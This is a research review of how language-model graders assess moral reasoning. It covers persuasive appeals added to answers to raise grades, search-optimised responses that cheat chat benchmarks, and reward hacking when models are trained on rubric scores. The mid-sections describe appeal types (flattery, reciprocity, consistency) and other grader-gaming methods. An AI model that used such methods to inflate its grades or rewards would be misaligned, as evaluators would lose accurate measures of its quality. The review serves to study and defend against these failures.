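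The reanalysis makes a good case that some criteria were too narrow and that low scores on MoReBench are weak evidence of poor moral reasoning. It doesn't establish that models weigh considerations well, although Zhu and Lazar say they can. High scores would support their claim only if an answer that listed the considerations without weighing them scored clearly lower.

Researchers could test this directly by writing such answers. For Ruth's case, one might read:

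> Ruth should report it, but she should tell Tom first. The patients on that ward depended on someone being awake, and only luck kept them safe. Tom could lose his job, and his child would suffer too. These are all serious matters, and Ruth should keep every one of them in mind when she speaks to him.

The answer clearly recommends reporting Tom and names what is at stake for everyone, but never explains why the risk to patients justifies reporting him. To test the rewritten criteria, the researchers would need a fully argued version of the same length, with the same recommendation and considerations, and would score both versions under the original and rewritten criteria. If the rewriting only removed unfair demands, the argued version should still score clearly higher under the new criteria. If the new criteria reward merely mentioning considerations, the two versions should score about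 the same. Independent experts would have to confirm that only the argued version weighs the considerations.

An easier first step would be to rescore existing material. Under the rewritten criteria, the low-quality arguments from the stress test should still score well below the high-quality ones. The older small models' answers should also still score well below the large models' answers, which they trailed by about 15 points on the original criteria. Zhu and Lazar rescored only newer small models, and they didn't rescore the experts' arguments.

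Even a rubric that rewarded weighing might not test whether the recommendation follows from that weighing. Zhu and Lazar concede that such a test would have to look for logical fallacies and check whether the recommendation is coherent with the main argument, which the current rubrics can't do. The mountaineering rubric awards 3 points for explaining how the reasoning justifies the conclusion and 2 for confirming that the conclusion aligns with the values in the analysis. But an answer could earn the 2 points just by claiming that its conclusion aligns with those values.

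A stricter test that demands explicit steps can still penalize a model for how it presents its reasoning, which is also a kind of style. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 frontier models could apply a moral principle and set out the steps from premises to verdict. The models scored poorly, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of this came from the output format and the task's framing.

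Another approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the recommendation changes. In a separate experiment, *MoReBench* replaced three models' thinking on the 30 stress-test dilemmas with an expert's argument. The models changed their choice in 81% to 92% of cases when the argument supported the opposite action, and in 1% to 10% when it supported their original choice. Models' recommendations therefore depend on the text of their reasoning. But each argument included the expert's recommendation, so a model could have copied the recommendation without following the argument. Removing the recommendation from each argument before inserting it would help show which happened.

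## Can an answer be written to win over the grader without reasoning better?

An author who knows that a language model will grade an answer can exploit this by adding remarks aimed at the grader, such as praise for its expertise. The author can also produce many answers and keep the one the grader scores highest, without needing to know why it scored well.

Remarks to the grader work through their meaning, if they work at all. A person reading the answer would notice them, and a developer could delete them without touching the argument. An answer found by search may contain nothing so recognisable. It may be very good, or it may exploit a weakness in the grader that nobody has identified. (Neither method changes the model that writes the answers, as training on the grader's scores would.)

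### Seven appeals added to wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested appeals on mathematics problems, where the score should depend only on the solution. They took up to 100 problems from each of six datasets and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation. Human reviewers checked that each solution still had a traceable line of reasoning. Fourteen language-model graders then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added appeal.

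The main analysis covers four graders: Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. With six datasets, that gives 24 conditions for each kind of appeal:

| Appeal | What the added remark does | Conditions where scores rose | Average change where they rose | Average change in all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims that the grader has approved similar work before | 22 | +3.6% | +3.2% |
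| Reciprocity | Asks the grader to reward the writer's effort | 23 | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Presents agreement as part of the grader's role or values | 20 | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims that an expert has approved the solution | 18 | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the grader's expertise | 16 | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | +1.4% | -0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions the writer's difficult circumstances | 7 | +0.9% | -1.0% |

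Hwang and colleagues published the averages in the fourth column, which leave out every condition where the appeal failed. The last column, calculated from their full results, includes the failures. With those included, the averages for the four most effective appeals fall only modestly, but flattery loses most of its apparent benefit, and appeals to the majority or to pity lower scores on average.

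The changes were also small. In the largest, an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one dataset by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. The same appeal raised Qwen 2.5 14B's average on the same problems from 3.53 to 3.59. Hwang and colleagues counted any increase as a success, so "23 of 24" shows only how consistently reciprocity raised scores. The conditions share the same problems and so aren't independent, but such a regular pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

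The main results don't include a version with a neutral added sentence, which would have shown whether any extra text raises scores. The appeals to pity and to the majority also added text but failed to raise scores, which is some evidence that extra text alone isn't enough.

The choice of grader affected scores more than any appeal did. Without an appeal, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the faulty solutions average scores between 3.88 and 4.40, while GPT-4o gave them between 2.58 and 3.29. Partial credit is reasonable for a solution with a single error, but the two graders differed by 0.8 to 1.3 points on every dataset.

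Because every solution contained an error, the experiment can't show whether appeals made graders more lenient with all answers or worse at telling good ones from bad.

### Larger graders, comparisons and warnings

Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger graders aren't substantially safer. Among the 14 models, appeals raised the scores that Llama 3.1 70B gave more often than those its 8B version gave, and raised GPT-4o's more often than GPT-4o mini's. They suggest that stronger models may understand persuasive language better and therefore respond to it more.

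The full results for GPT-4o point to a different conclusion. Appeals raised the scores it gave in only 14 of 42 conditions and lowered them in the other 28. Claims of majority support lowered scores on all six datasets, by 2.6% to 6.5%. Averaged over every appeal and dataset, scores fell by about 0.7%. Adding an appeal chosen at random would probably have lowered an answer's score, although reciprocity raised scores on five datasets and consistency on four.

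Measuring only how often and how much scores rose hides this kind of resistance. The paper's introduction calls GPT-4o the most robust of the graders, but the paper later describes it as more susceptible than its smaller version. The two Qwen models in the main analysis differed little, with average changes of +1.5% for the 14B model and +1.1% for the 72B model. Larger size evidently doesn't guarantee resistance, but these figures don't show that larger graders are easier to persuade.

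All 14 graders date from April 2025 or earlier. In a more recent test, from October 2026, Cai and colleagues used visual questions and arguments for the answer instead of remarks to the grader. They found no relationship between how rhetorical a persuasion technique was and how many wrong answers it led graders to accept. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, reduced correct rejections by 15.2 percentage points, and simply packing in information reduced them by 14.4. The most effective techniques also differed between graders. However, all the arguments included evidence for the answer, whereas the appeals in the mathematics study added none.

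Pairwise grading didn't remove the effect, at least for Qwen 2.5 14B, the only grader that Hwang and colleagues tested this way. They gave it two solutions to each of 100 problems, in both orders, and added appeals to one set. That set originally won 36% of comparisons and lost 41%, with the rest tied. Five of the six appeals in the published results raised its win rate to between 40.5% and 42%, and pity lowered it slightly. (The text refers to seven appeals, but the results omit flattery.)

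Most of the gain came from ties. With the consistency appeal, for example, ties fell from 23% to 17.5%, while the other set's win rate fell only from 41% to 40.5%. The appeals seem to have helped mainly when the grader had no clear preference. This was still enough to reverse the overall result, but a change of about six points on 100 problems is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

Combining appeals had a larger effect on the same grader. Appeals to consistency and identity together raised its scores by about 8% on average, compared with roughly 2% for consistency alone and 1.5% for identity alone. Hwang and colleagues report only the ten most effective of the 21 possible pairs, so the other pairs probably had smaller effects.

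They also tried two changes to the grader's prompt on one dataset. A warning to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced the effect of some appeals, including consistency, but didn't work against identity or reciprocity. Developers often ask a grader to explain its reasoning before scoring so that it grades more carefully, but this tended to make the appeals more effective because the grader often worked them into its justification.

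### Answers found by search

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that one response optimised by search, identical for every question and relevant to none, could reach a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. Fixed responses that only tried to persuade the same grader won less than 1%.

The grader in that test was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Arena-Hard, where a similar response built for that benchmark also scored highly, now has new prompts, newer graders such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, and an option to control for style, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, a summary of the benchmark's software. The old win rate is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen today. Controlling for style wouldn't necessarily help, though. The irrelevant response was short, so AlpacaEval's adjustment for length raised its win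 rate, which was 76.9% before the adjustment.

Search can also inflate grades when nobody intends to deceive the grader. Suppose a grader wrongly passes one poor answer in 20. A single poor answer has a 5% chance of passing. If a developer generates 50 poor answers and keeps the one with the highest grade, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 - 0.95^50 = 0.92

This assumes the grader's errors are independent. If the grader makes the same mistake about every answer to a question, the chance will be lower for most questions and higher for a few. In both cases, the developer can get a pass without any improvement in reasoning.

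*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents a similar problem in tests of whether a model can be made to produce harmful content. A grader labels each output as harmful or harmless, so each false alarm counts as a successful attack. One method samples up to 10,000 outputs per request and succeeds if the grader flags any of them. In one comparison, this method appeared the most successful, but it was the least successful once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

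To measure the graders' errors, the team collected human labels for 6,642 outputs from four open-weight models. The models were responding to 100 harmful requests, submitted either directly or through one of four attack methods. The team then compared the human labels with the judgments of four graders built for safety evaluation. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the graders did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

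Changing the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. For outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers measured how well a grader called JailJudge ranked harmful outputs above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Using several graders also offered little protection, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

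The outputs were unusually hard to grade, however. The team asked people to label only outputs that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any grader should recognise. Accuracy on everything the models wrote would probably have been much higher. The selection also shows how unreliable the first grader was under these conditions, since people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs the wrong way round.)

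Human labellers didn't rate the outputs as more harmful when the attacks were optimised further. The graders' scores didn't rise consistently either, so there is no clear sign that the attacks got better at fooling the graders. The filter limits this finding too, because a sample that excludes most refusals will miss much of the effect of an attack that works by turning refusals into compliance. The paper's appendix supports this explanation, suggesting that attacks overcome refusals without making the resulting content any worse.

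The four graders judged whether a text was harmful, which is a narrower question than whether a moral argument is good, and nobody designed the attacks to fool a grader. Even so, the study gives developers a reason to doubt that a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers will hold for answers produced by a search.

### Is moral grading more exposed?

None of these experiments used moral answers, so any conclusion about moral grading is an inference. Moral grading is probably easier to game, mainly because it has no answer key. A grader can redo a doubtful calculation, whatever the writer claims about experts or effort, but it can't check advice to Ruth this way.

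Evidence from other tasks fits this concern. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested graders against deliberate manipulation. The graders failed to prefer a good reference answer in about 62% to 74% of comparisons on summarising and code generation, compared with 28% to 31% on logic, mathematics and factual recall. Moral advice seems closer to summarising, because the grader has to balance qualities such as relevance and completeness, which a manipulative passage can imitate.

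Researchers would also find it harder to prove that manipulation had occurred. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in law, where two advocates try to persuade a model acting as judge. Researchers can check whether persuasion led the judge to the right answer when the legal question is easy, but hard questions have no accepted answer. If an added sentence raised the grade of an answer to Ruth, researchers would have to show that the sentence added nothing to the argument before calling it manipulation.

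That can be difficult, because several of the seven appeals resemble legitimate parts of a moral answer:

| Appeal | Irrelevant to the argument | Potentially relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An ethicist has approved this answer | Ruth's professional code requires her to report risks to patients |
| Pity | The writer worked under difficult conditions | Tom may lose the income that supports his child |
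| Majority | Most readers agree with this answer | Other nurses on the ward rely on incidents being reported |

Appeals to identity are the hardest to separate from moral reasoning, because moral arguments normally rely on values that the writer hopes the reader shares. An answer might tell Ruth that anyone who cares about patients would want to prevent another incident. The shared value is part of the reasoning if the answer then explains how reporting would do so, but an answer that only implies a caring person would agree pressures the reader without giving a reason. A filter that looks for remarks about grading would miss this appeal because it never mentions a grader. A general warning to ignore persuasion might not help either, because a good moral argument is supposed to persuade.

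Flattery and reciprocity should be easier to detect, because whether the grader is an expert or the writer has worked hard is irrelevant to what Ruth should do.

Moral grading could also be less exposed than mathematics was in Hwang and colleagues' test. Their graders gave one overall score, whereas a rubric requires a separate verdict on each criterion. Praise for the grader can't meet a criterion about Tom's family situation, and an appeal would have to sway several borderline verdicts to make a large difference.

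Appeals may also backfire on moral questions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* added short persuasive cues to 2,939 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and asked four models who was at fault. The models often put more blame on narrators who insisted that they had done nothing wrong. Blame also increased when narrators admitted to a pattern of similar behaviour or reported that other people disapproved. The models changed their verdicts most often in morally ambiguous cases, especially those where they had originally blamed nobody.

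Some of those changes may have been reasonable, since a pattern of bad behaviour is evidence about the narrator. The models were also judging people's conduct, and a model that judges self-justifying narrators more harshly may not mark down self-promoting answers. Still, the results suggest that a clumsy appeal could lower the grade of a moral answer.

More capable graders might resist emotional appeals better, although the evidence again concerns judgements of conduct. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* reports that adding emotion to a scenario reversed up to 20% of verdicts on whether an action was acceptable, with smaller effects in more capable models. Hwang and colleagues describe a different pattern for appeals in mathematics, so we can't safely generalise about how a grader's size affects its resistance.

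Searching for high-scoring answers may be the greater risk for a moral grader that uses a rubric, because it doesn't depend on appeals to the grader. Someone who generated many answers about Ruth and kept the highest-scoring one would tend to select whatever the rubric and grader reward most easily. On a rubric like the mountaineering one, the winner might be an answer that mentions every consideration but barely weighs them against each other. A developer checking for flattery or pleas to the grader would miss it, because it would look like ordinary moral advice.

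## What does a model learn when a moral grader's verdict is its reward?

Training on a grader's scores changes the model itself, unlike picking the best of many answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start trying to maximize it. When this happens to a reward in machine learning, researchers call it reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it with a simple equation:

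grade = true quality + bias + noise

A grade can be treated as the sum of quality, bias and noise. Bias is whatever the grader rewards besides quality, such as length, and noise is random error. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias. A developer sees only the total, so a rising grade could mean better reasoning, more bias or both.

The most detailed evidence on moral answers comes from Google DeepMind. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model to argue about moral dilemmas, using its own verdicts on those arguments as the reward. They reasoned that a model that learned to argue well would probably judge well too.

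### Training a model on its own verdicts

The dilemmas came from the novels *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model extracted 185 candidates and wrote the two competing duties in each as logical statements. A program then checked that a person could fulfil either duty alone but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. Ruth's case might have failed, because she could protect the patients by reporting Tom and still help him keep his job. The check rules out such compromises, but only the grader's verdict addresses which duty matters more.

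De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks (Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which made 780 prompts. Each prompt assigned one framework and asked for a clear recommendation. The model in training was Gemma-4 E4B, with about 4.5 billion effective parameters. For each prompt, training went through these steps:

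1. The model wrote eight answers, with some thinking before each one.
2. The same model compared the answers in pairs. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and it judged each pair in both orders, for a total of 56 verdicts.
3. If the choice changed when the order changed (a presentation flip), the pair counted as a tie.
4. A statistical model converted the wins, losses and ties into a strength score for each answer.
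5. A length adjustment lowered the scores of answers that were longer than the group's average and raised the scores of shorter ones.
6. The algorithm made answers that scored above the rest of their group more likely, and the others less likely.

The last step applied only to the words of the visible answer. The researchers did not use the reward to train the thinking directly, because they wanted to limit the pressure on it.

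The grader's instructions listed 15 aspects of argument quality, grouped under logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how well an argument helps to resolve the issue and answers objections). The grader considered all 15, then gave a verdict on each group and one on overall quality. Only the overall verdict counted towards the reward. The grader was also instructed to ignore length and style unless an aspect required otherwise, but some aspects, such as clarity and emotional appeal, are partly about style.

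The grader was the model itself, so it changed as training went on. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the model in training also judged whether its own moral answers met a set of ethical criteria, and its confidence in a "yes" determined the reward.

### How often the grader agreed with people

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues checked the grader on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments on 15 topics, which crowd workers had already rated for quality. The grader compared each pair in both orders. Before training, it chose the same argument both times for about two thirds of the pairs, and in 78.5% of those it chose the one people had rated higher. It gave no usable verdict on the other 33.5%, nearly always because its choice changed with the order. Across all pairs, it agreed with people about 52% of the time and disagreed 14% of the time.

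Counting unresolved pairs as ties keeps most of that inconsistency out of the reward. A bigger concern is that the grader was less reliable when two arguments were close in quality. It agreed with people in 93.3% of resolved pairs where they strongly preferred one argument, but in only 55.0%, little better than chance, where they rated the two about equally. During training, the grader compared eight answers by the same model to the same prompt, and many of those were probably close in quality. The 78.5% figure may therefore overstate how well the reward tracked quality.

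The check also used human arguments rather than the model's own. Its ratings measured argument quality, which isn't quite the same as the quality of moral reasoning, since a persuasive case for the wrong side of a dilemma could rate highly.

A grader with 31 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate on the pairs it resolved (80.4%), but it left just 10.7% unresolved. Training raised the share of pairs the small grader left unresolved to 47.3%, but on pairs it resolved both before and after training, it agreed with people about as often as before.

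### More "must", less "because"

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tracked 101 features of wording, layout and length. Training went through the prompts twice, so they compared the answers from the second pass with those from the first. They also trained two variants, one on dilemmas made up by a model instead of dilemmas from novels, and one with the training signal applied to the thinking as well. In all three runs, 58 of the 101 features changed in the same direction.

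The answers came to sound more like rulings. Use of "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations, more than most other features, but by only 0.26 after adjusting for length, so about three quarters of the increase accompanied longer answers. "Because" became 22% to 29% less common under four of the five frameworks, and concessions such as "although" and "even if" also declined. Sentences got shorter, and bullet points replaced headings and numbered lists.

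Two invented sentences about Ruth show how such a change might look. The first style is more common early in training:

> Ruth should report it because the next patients need someone who is awake, even though Tom could lose his job.

The second is more common later:

> The next patients need someone who is awake. Ruth must therefore report it.

Both give the same advice and the same reason, but the second leaves out the cost to Tom. Losing "because" does no harm here, since "therefore" makes the same connection in the opposite order. Losing the concession is worse, because weighing a dilemma requires saying what counts against the verdict. Word counts can't show how often the trained model dropped a concession and how often it just reworded it.

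Counting "must" has a similar problem. In the paper's example from late in training, the model writes that "we must move beyond sentimentality" to resolve a dilemma about execution. This "must" introduces the next step of the argument rather than an obligation for anyone in the dilemma.

"Can", "may" and "might" also became more common under every framework except the Kantian one, so the researchers describe the new style as decisive rather than dogmatic.

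By contrast, Kantian vocabulary fell from 21.9 to 18.9 words per 1,000 under Kantian prompts. This counts against the simple explanation that the grader rewards ethical jargon and the model learns to use more of it. But the prompts had already told the model to argue as a Kantian, so there may have been little room for an increase. The answers also got longer, so the number of Kantian words in each answer may not have fallen.

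Within groups of eight answers to the same prompt, answers that used "must" and "should" more often tended to earn a higher reward, and this link was stronger than for any other register feature. Features linked to a higher reward generally became more common (a correlation of 0.61), although bullet points did so despite a slightly negative link. But answers that used "must" more often may also have been better argued. To isolate the effect of the word, the researchers would have needed pairs of answers with the same content that differed only in wording, such as "must" versus "has good reason to".

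One suspicion was that the grader mainly rewarded rhetoric. On the human-written arguments, its overall verdict matched its verdict on rhetoric more often (93.7%) than its verdict on logic (82.4%). On the model's own answers, however, the overall reward followed dialectic most closely, then logic, then rhetoric. This second result is mildly reassuring, but the grader gave all four verdicts in a single response, and its "logic" verdict may itself have depended on style.

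The reward is a more likely source of the register than the novels' nineteenth-century prose, because training on made-up dilemmas reproduced 69% of the significant changes at nearly full strength.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 already trained models nearly always justified their moral choices in the language of the highest stages of moral development, which appeal to general principles. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that models pick up this language through alignment training, but acknowledges that its evidence is only correlational. The DeepMind experiment adds a case in which moral language changed during training, mostly in the direction the reward favored, though in only one small model.

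### Firmer verdicts without better judgement

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on three benchmarks that weren't part of its training. MoralChoice offers two actions in each scenario and shows whether the model's choice survives a change of order. ELEPHANT uses 1,391 posts from people seeking everyday advice. In MORABLES, the model picks the moral of a fable from five options. Lower is better for every measure except the last:

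| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation flips on ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Framing acceptance | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct morals for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first two rows show a model that commits to a verdict and keeps it when the options are swapped. The other three show no sign of better judgement. Training barely changed moral sycophancy, which means siding with whoever tells the story. A sycophantic model would support Ruth if she described the incident and Tom if he did. Framing acceptance, which means adopting the user's premises without examining them, became more common. If Ruth asked how to protect Tom from an unfair report, a model that accepted her framing would help her without questioning whether the report was unfair. Accuracy on the fables fell slightly,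 but by more than chance variation between fables would explain.

The figures for indirect advice and framing acceptance are less certain than the others because each version of the model scored its own replies. Scores from a fixed 31-billion-parameter grader in the same model family also showed both changes in the same direction, but at very different levels. With that grader, the rate of framing acceptance was 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, compared with 5.2% and 7.5% when the small model scored itself. We can be fairly confident that framing acceptance rose, but its actual frequency is uncertain.

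Even the more direct advice is an improvement only if the model doesn't drop useful conditions along with the evasions.

Prompting can also produce consistency more easily than training. Putting four worked examples in the original model's prompt reduced presentation flips to 2.1%, compared with 6.6% for the trained model. Four examples chosen at random reduced them to 4.3%, but also raised framing acceptance to 81.4% by the model's own scoring. A model can evidently become very consistent while accepting most of what the user assumes.

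The researchers suggest that decisiveness is connected to accepting a prompt's framing, because a model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs premises, and the easiest ones to use are those in the prompt. This is plausible, but they haven't tested whether the two behaviors increased together during training.

Consistency also didn't carry over to the model's role as a grader. When the trained model graded human arguments, its presentation flips rose from 29.9% to 38.5% of pairs.

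The experiment has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They trained one small model and ran each configuration once, so another run could give somewhat different results. Every run used self-grading, so we don't know whether a separate, fixed grader would have produced the same register. Most importantly, no person rated the trained model's arguments. Its judgement didn't improve on the benchmarks, but people might still find its later arguments clearer or better reasoned than its early ones.

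### Why the answers grew despite a length penalty

During training, the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words, even though the reward included a penalty for length:

reward = strength score - 0.30 × (length - average length of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's lengths

The penalty depends only on how an answer compares with the other seven answers to the same prompt. Suppose that the eight answers have 710, 730, 730, 770, 790, 830, 830 and 850 words. Their average is 780 and their standard deviation is 50, so the longest answer loses 0.30 × 70 ÷ 50 = 0.42 points and the shortest gains 0.42. The table shows what happens if every answer grows by 300 words, and what happens if only the 790-word answer does:

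| Case | Average length | Standard deviation | Longest answer | Its penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 780 | 50 | 850 | 0.42 |
| All eight grow by 300 words | 1,080 | 50 | 1,150 | 0.42 |
| Only one grows by 300 words | 817.5 | 114 | 1,090 | 0.71 |

If all eight answers grow by 300 words, each one's difference from the average stays the same, so none is penalized for the extra words. An answer that grows alone is penalized, but one very long answer also increases the standard deviation, so the penalty in a group of eight can never exceed about 0.8 points.

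Before the penalty applied, the grader gave higher scores to the longer answers in a group, as some graders of untrained models also do. The penalty cancelled that advantage almost exactly. But this removed only one reason for answers to grow, and when the whole group grew longer for other reasons, nothing counteracted it.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues therefore deny that the model was gaming length. They see the longer answers as a by-product of the new register, since answers with more of the rewarded wording also tended to be longer. The reward acted directly only on the visible answer, and the model's thinking shrank from 392 to 265 words as its answers grew. They add that the algorithm may favour longer answers because it averages over an answer's words.

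One variant supports part of this account. When the training signal also applied to the thinking, the thinking grew by 47% and the answers by only 17%, compared with 38% in the main run. The rest of the account is untested. Even if the model was never rewarded for length itself, its longer answers could still get too much credit later. If a developer used the same grader without the penalty to compare the trained model with the original, the comparison would probably favor the trained model unfairly.

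A fixed limit would have stopped this kind of growth. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write research plans and found in early experiments that the plans became much longer. It then set a strict maximum length for the final plan and penalized any plan that exceeded it, but left the thinking unlimited. A 900-word limit would have taken points from all eight of the longer answers in the table's second row.

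### Training on the MoReBench rubrics

The DeepMind grader compared whole arguments. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, instead used MoReBench's rubrics as the reward. Running GPT-5 as the grader throughout training would have cost too much, so they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate its verdicts. This model agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the benchmark's public dilemmas and 69% on a second part, where answers must follow an assigned ethical theory.

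The reward was the weighted share of positive criteria an answer met, minus the weighted share of negative criteria it triggered. With the most effective training algorithm, the score of Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 0.37 to 0.67 on the public dilemmas and from 0.45 to 0.76 on the theory part. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 0.25 on both.

These gains are large, but Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings or scores from an independent grader. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the small grader usually agreed with GPT-5 on the public dilemmas. However, they measured that agreement before the models were trained on the grader's verdicts, and training could have led the models towards answers that the grader misjudges. The theory part is more worrying, because the grader disagreed with GPT-5 on almost a third of verdicts there.

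The trained models' answers also became hard to tell apart. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poor dress. Zhang and colleagues compared six answers from models trained with three algorithms. All six analysed the situation, listed the pros and cons of two options, and advised the blogger to publish an honest but constructive review and contact the brand privately.

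That advice is sensible, and the researchers conclude that good moral answers may be less varied than good solutions to mathematics problems. They found that high-scoring moral answers clustered more tightly in meaning. But the same small grader scored those answers, so they may have clustered because it gives higher scores to one template. MoReBench's rubrics mostly leave the verdict open, so it is more surprising that the answers shared a recommendation than that they shared a layout.

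### Do the gains survive another grader?

Two experiments from 2026 used independent graders to track models during rubric training. Both used medical and scientific questions rather than moral ones, but their rubrics work much like MoReBench's.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared each training grader with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as satisfied. They counted the grader's verdict on a criterion as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

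With GPT-4o mini as the training grader, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. By the end, the panel rejected most of the model's apparent new successes. With GPT-oss-120b, which is also MoReBench's grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The better grader helped but still gave some undeserved credit.

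The most common mistake, 33% of wrong credits, was to pass a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some. In another 21%, the grader accepted text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. Such mistakes would matter in moral grading. The most important criterion in the small rubric for Ruth's case requires an answer to weigh the risk to patients against the consequences for Tom and to justify the result. If a grader often passed answers that weighed the two without justifying the result, a model could learn to leave out the justification.

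Accurate grading didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with GPT-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness, 1.1 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

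Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by rewarding additions. About 90% of the weight in their rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. They haven't tested this explanation by changing the rubrics. MoReBench's rubrics have a similar imbalance, so training on them could have the same effect. The judgements without rubrics also came from language models, so they don't prove what doctors or patients would prefer.

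In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same test answers. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. The size of the gap means little, since one grader may just be stricter. But if Claude were too strict by a constant amount, its score would still have risen as the answers improved. The decline suggests that the answers were getting worse, or that Claude's errors changed as the answers did.

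Randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it. Claude's score on scientific questions fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric, and 16.4 points when each step left out about half the criteria.

Other experiments had better outcomes. Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the original model as the grader and rubrics that another model had drawn from published papers. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans over the original's for 70% of the research goals. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a rubric reward improved a system's information retrieval, and the gains remained when two graders from different model families scored the answers without the rubric.

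Rubric training can therefore produce real improvements, even when a model grades itself. Goel and colleagues kept their grader fixed, limited the length of the plans and gave the grader detailed requirements for each research goal, but their experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most. The MoReBench gains still need a human comparison like theirs, in which readers who haven't seen the rubrics say whether they prefer the trained model's moral advice to the original model's.

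## How can a moral grader be tested and corrected for style?

A developer who plans to use a grader's verdicts to rank or train models can first measure how much style alone changes those verdicts. The test needs only some dilemmas, a few careful readers and access to the grader. Correcting a bias is harder because the correction can also remove credit an answer deserved.

### A test with matched answers

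The test uses content-matched pairs:

1. Collect at least 100 dilemmas like those the grader will face, and write a plain, well-reasoned answer to each.
2. Copy each answer and change one style cue, for example by adding solemn phrases that make no new claims. Make another copy with the same number of extra words but no moral content.
3. Ask several people who don't know the purpose of the test whether all the versions recommend the same action, for the same reasons and with the same confidence. Discard any set that fails.
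4. Have the grader score each version separately, then compare the versions in pairs, in both orders.
5. Report the average change in score and the share of pairs won, with a margin of error for each.

Each dilemma also needs an answer that sounds ethical but doesn't weigh any considerations, like the ornate answer about Ruth. This answer and the plain one serve as controls. A grader that gave every answer 70 out of 100 would pass the test for style, because no cue would change its scores, but it would fail to rank the well-reasoned answer above the empty one.

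Soumik built pairs of this kind to test how formatting affects the five graders from the audit of length bias. Each pair had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On a scale where +1 means a grader always chose markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10.

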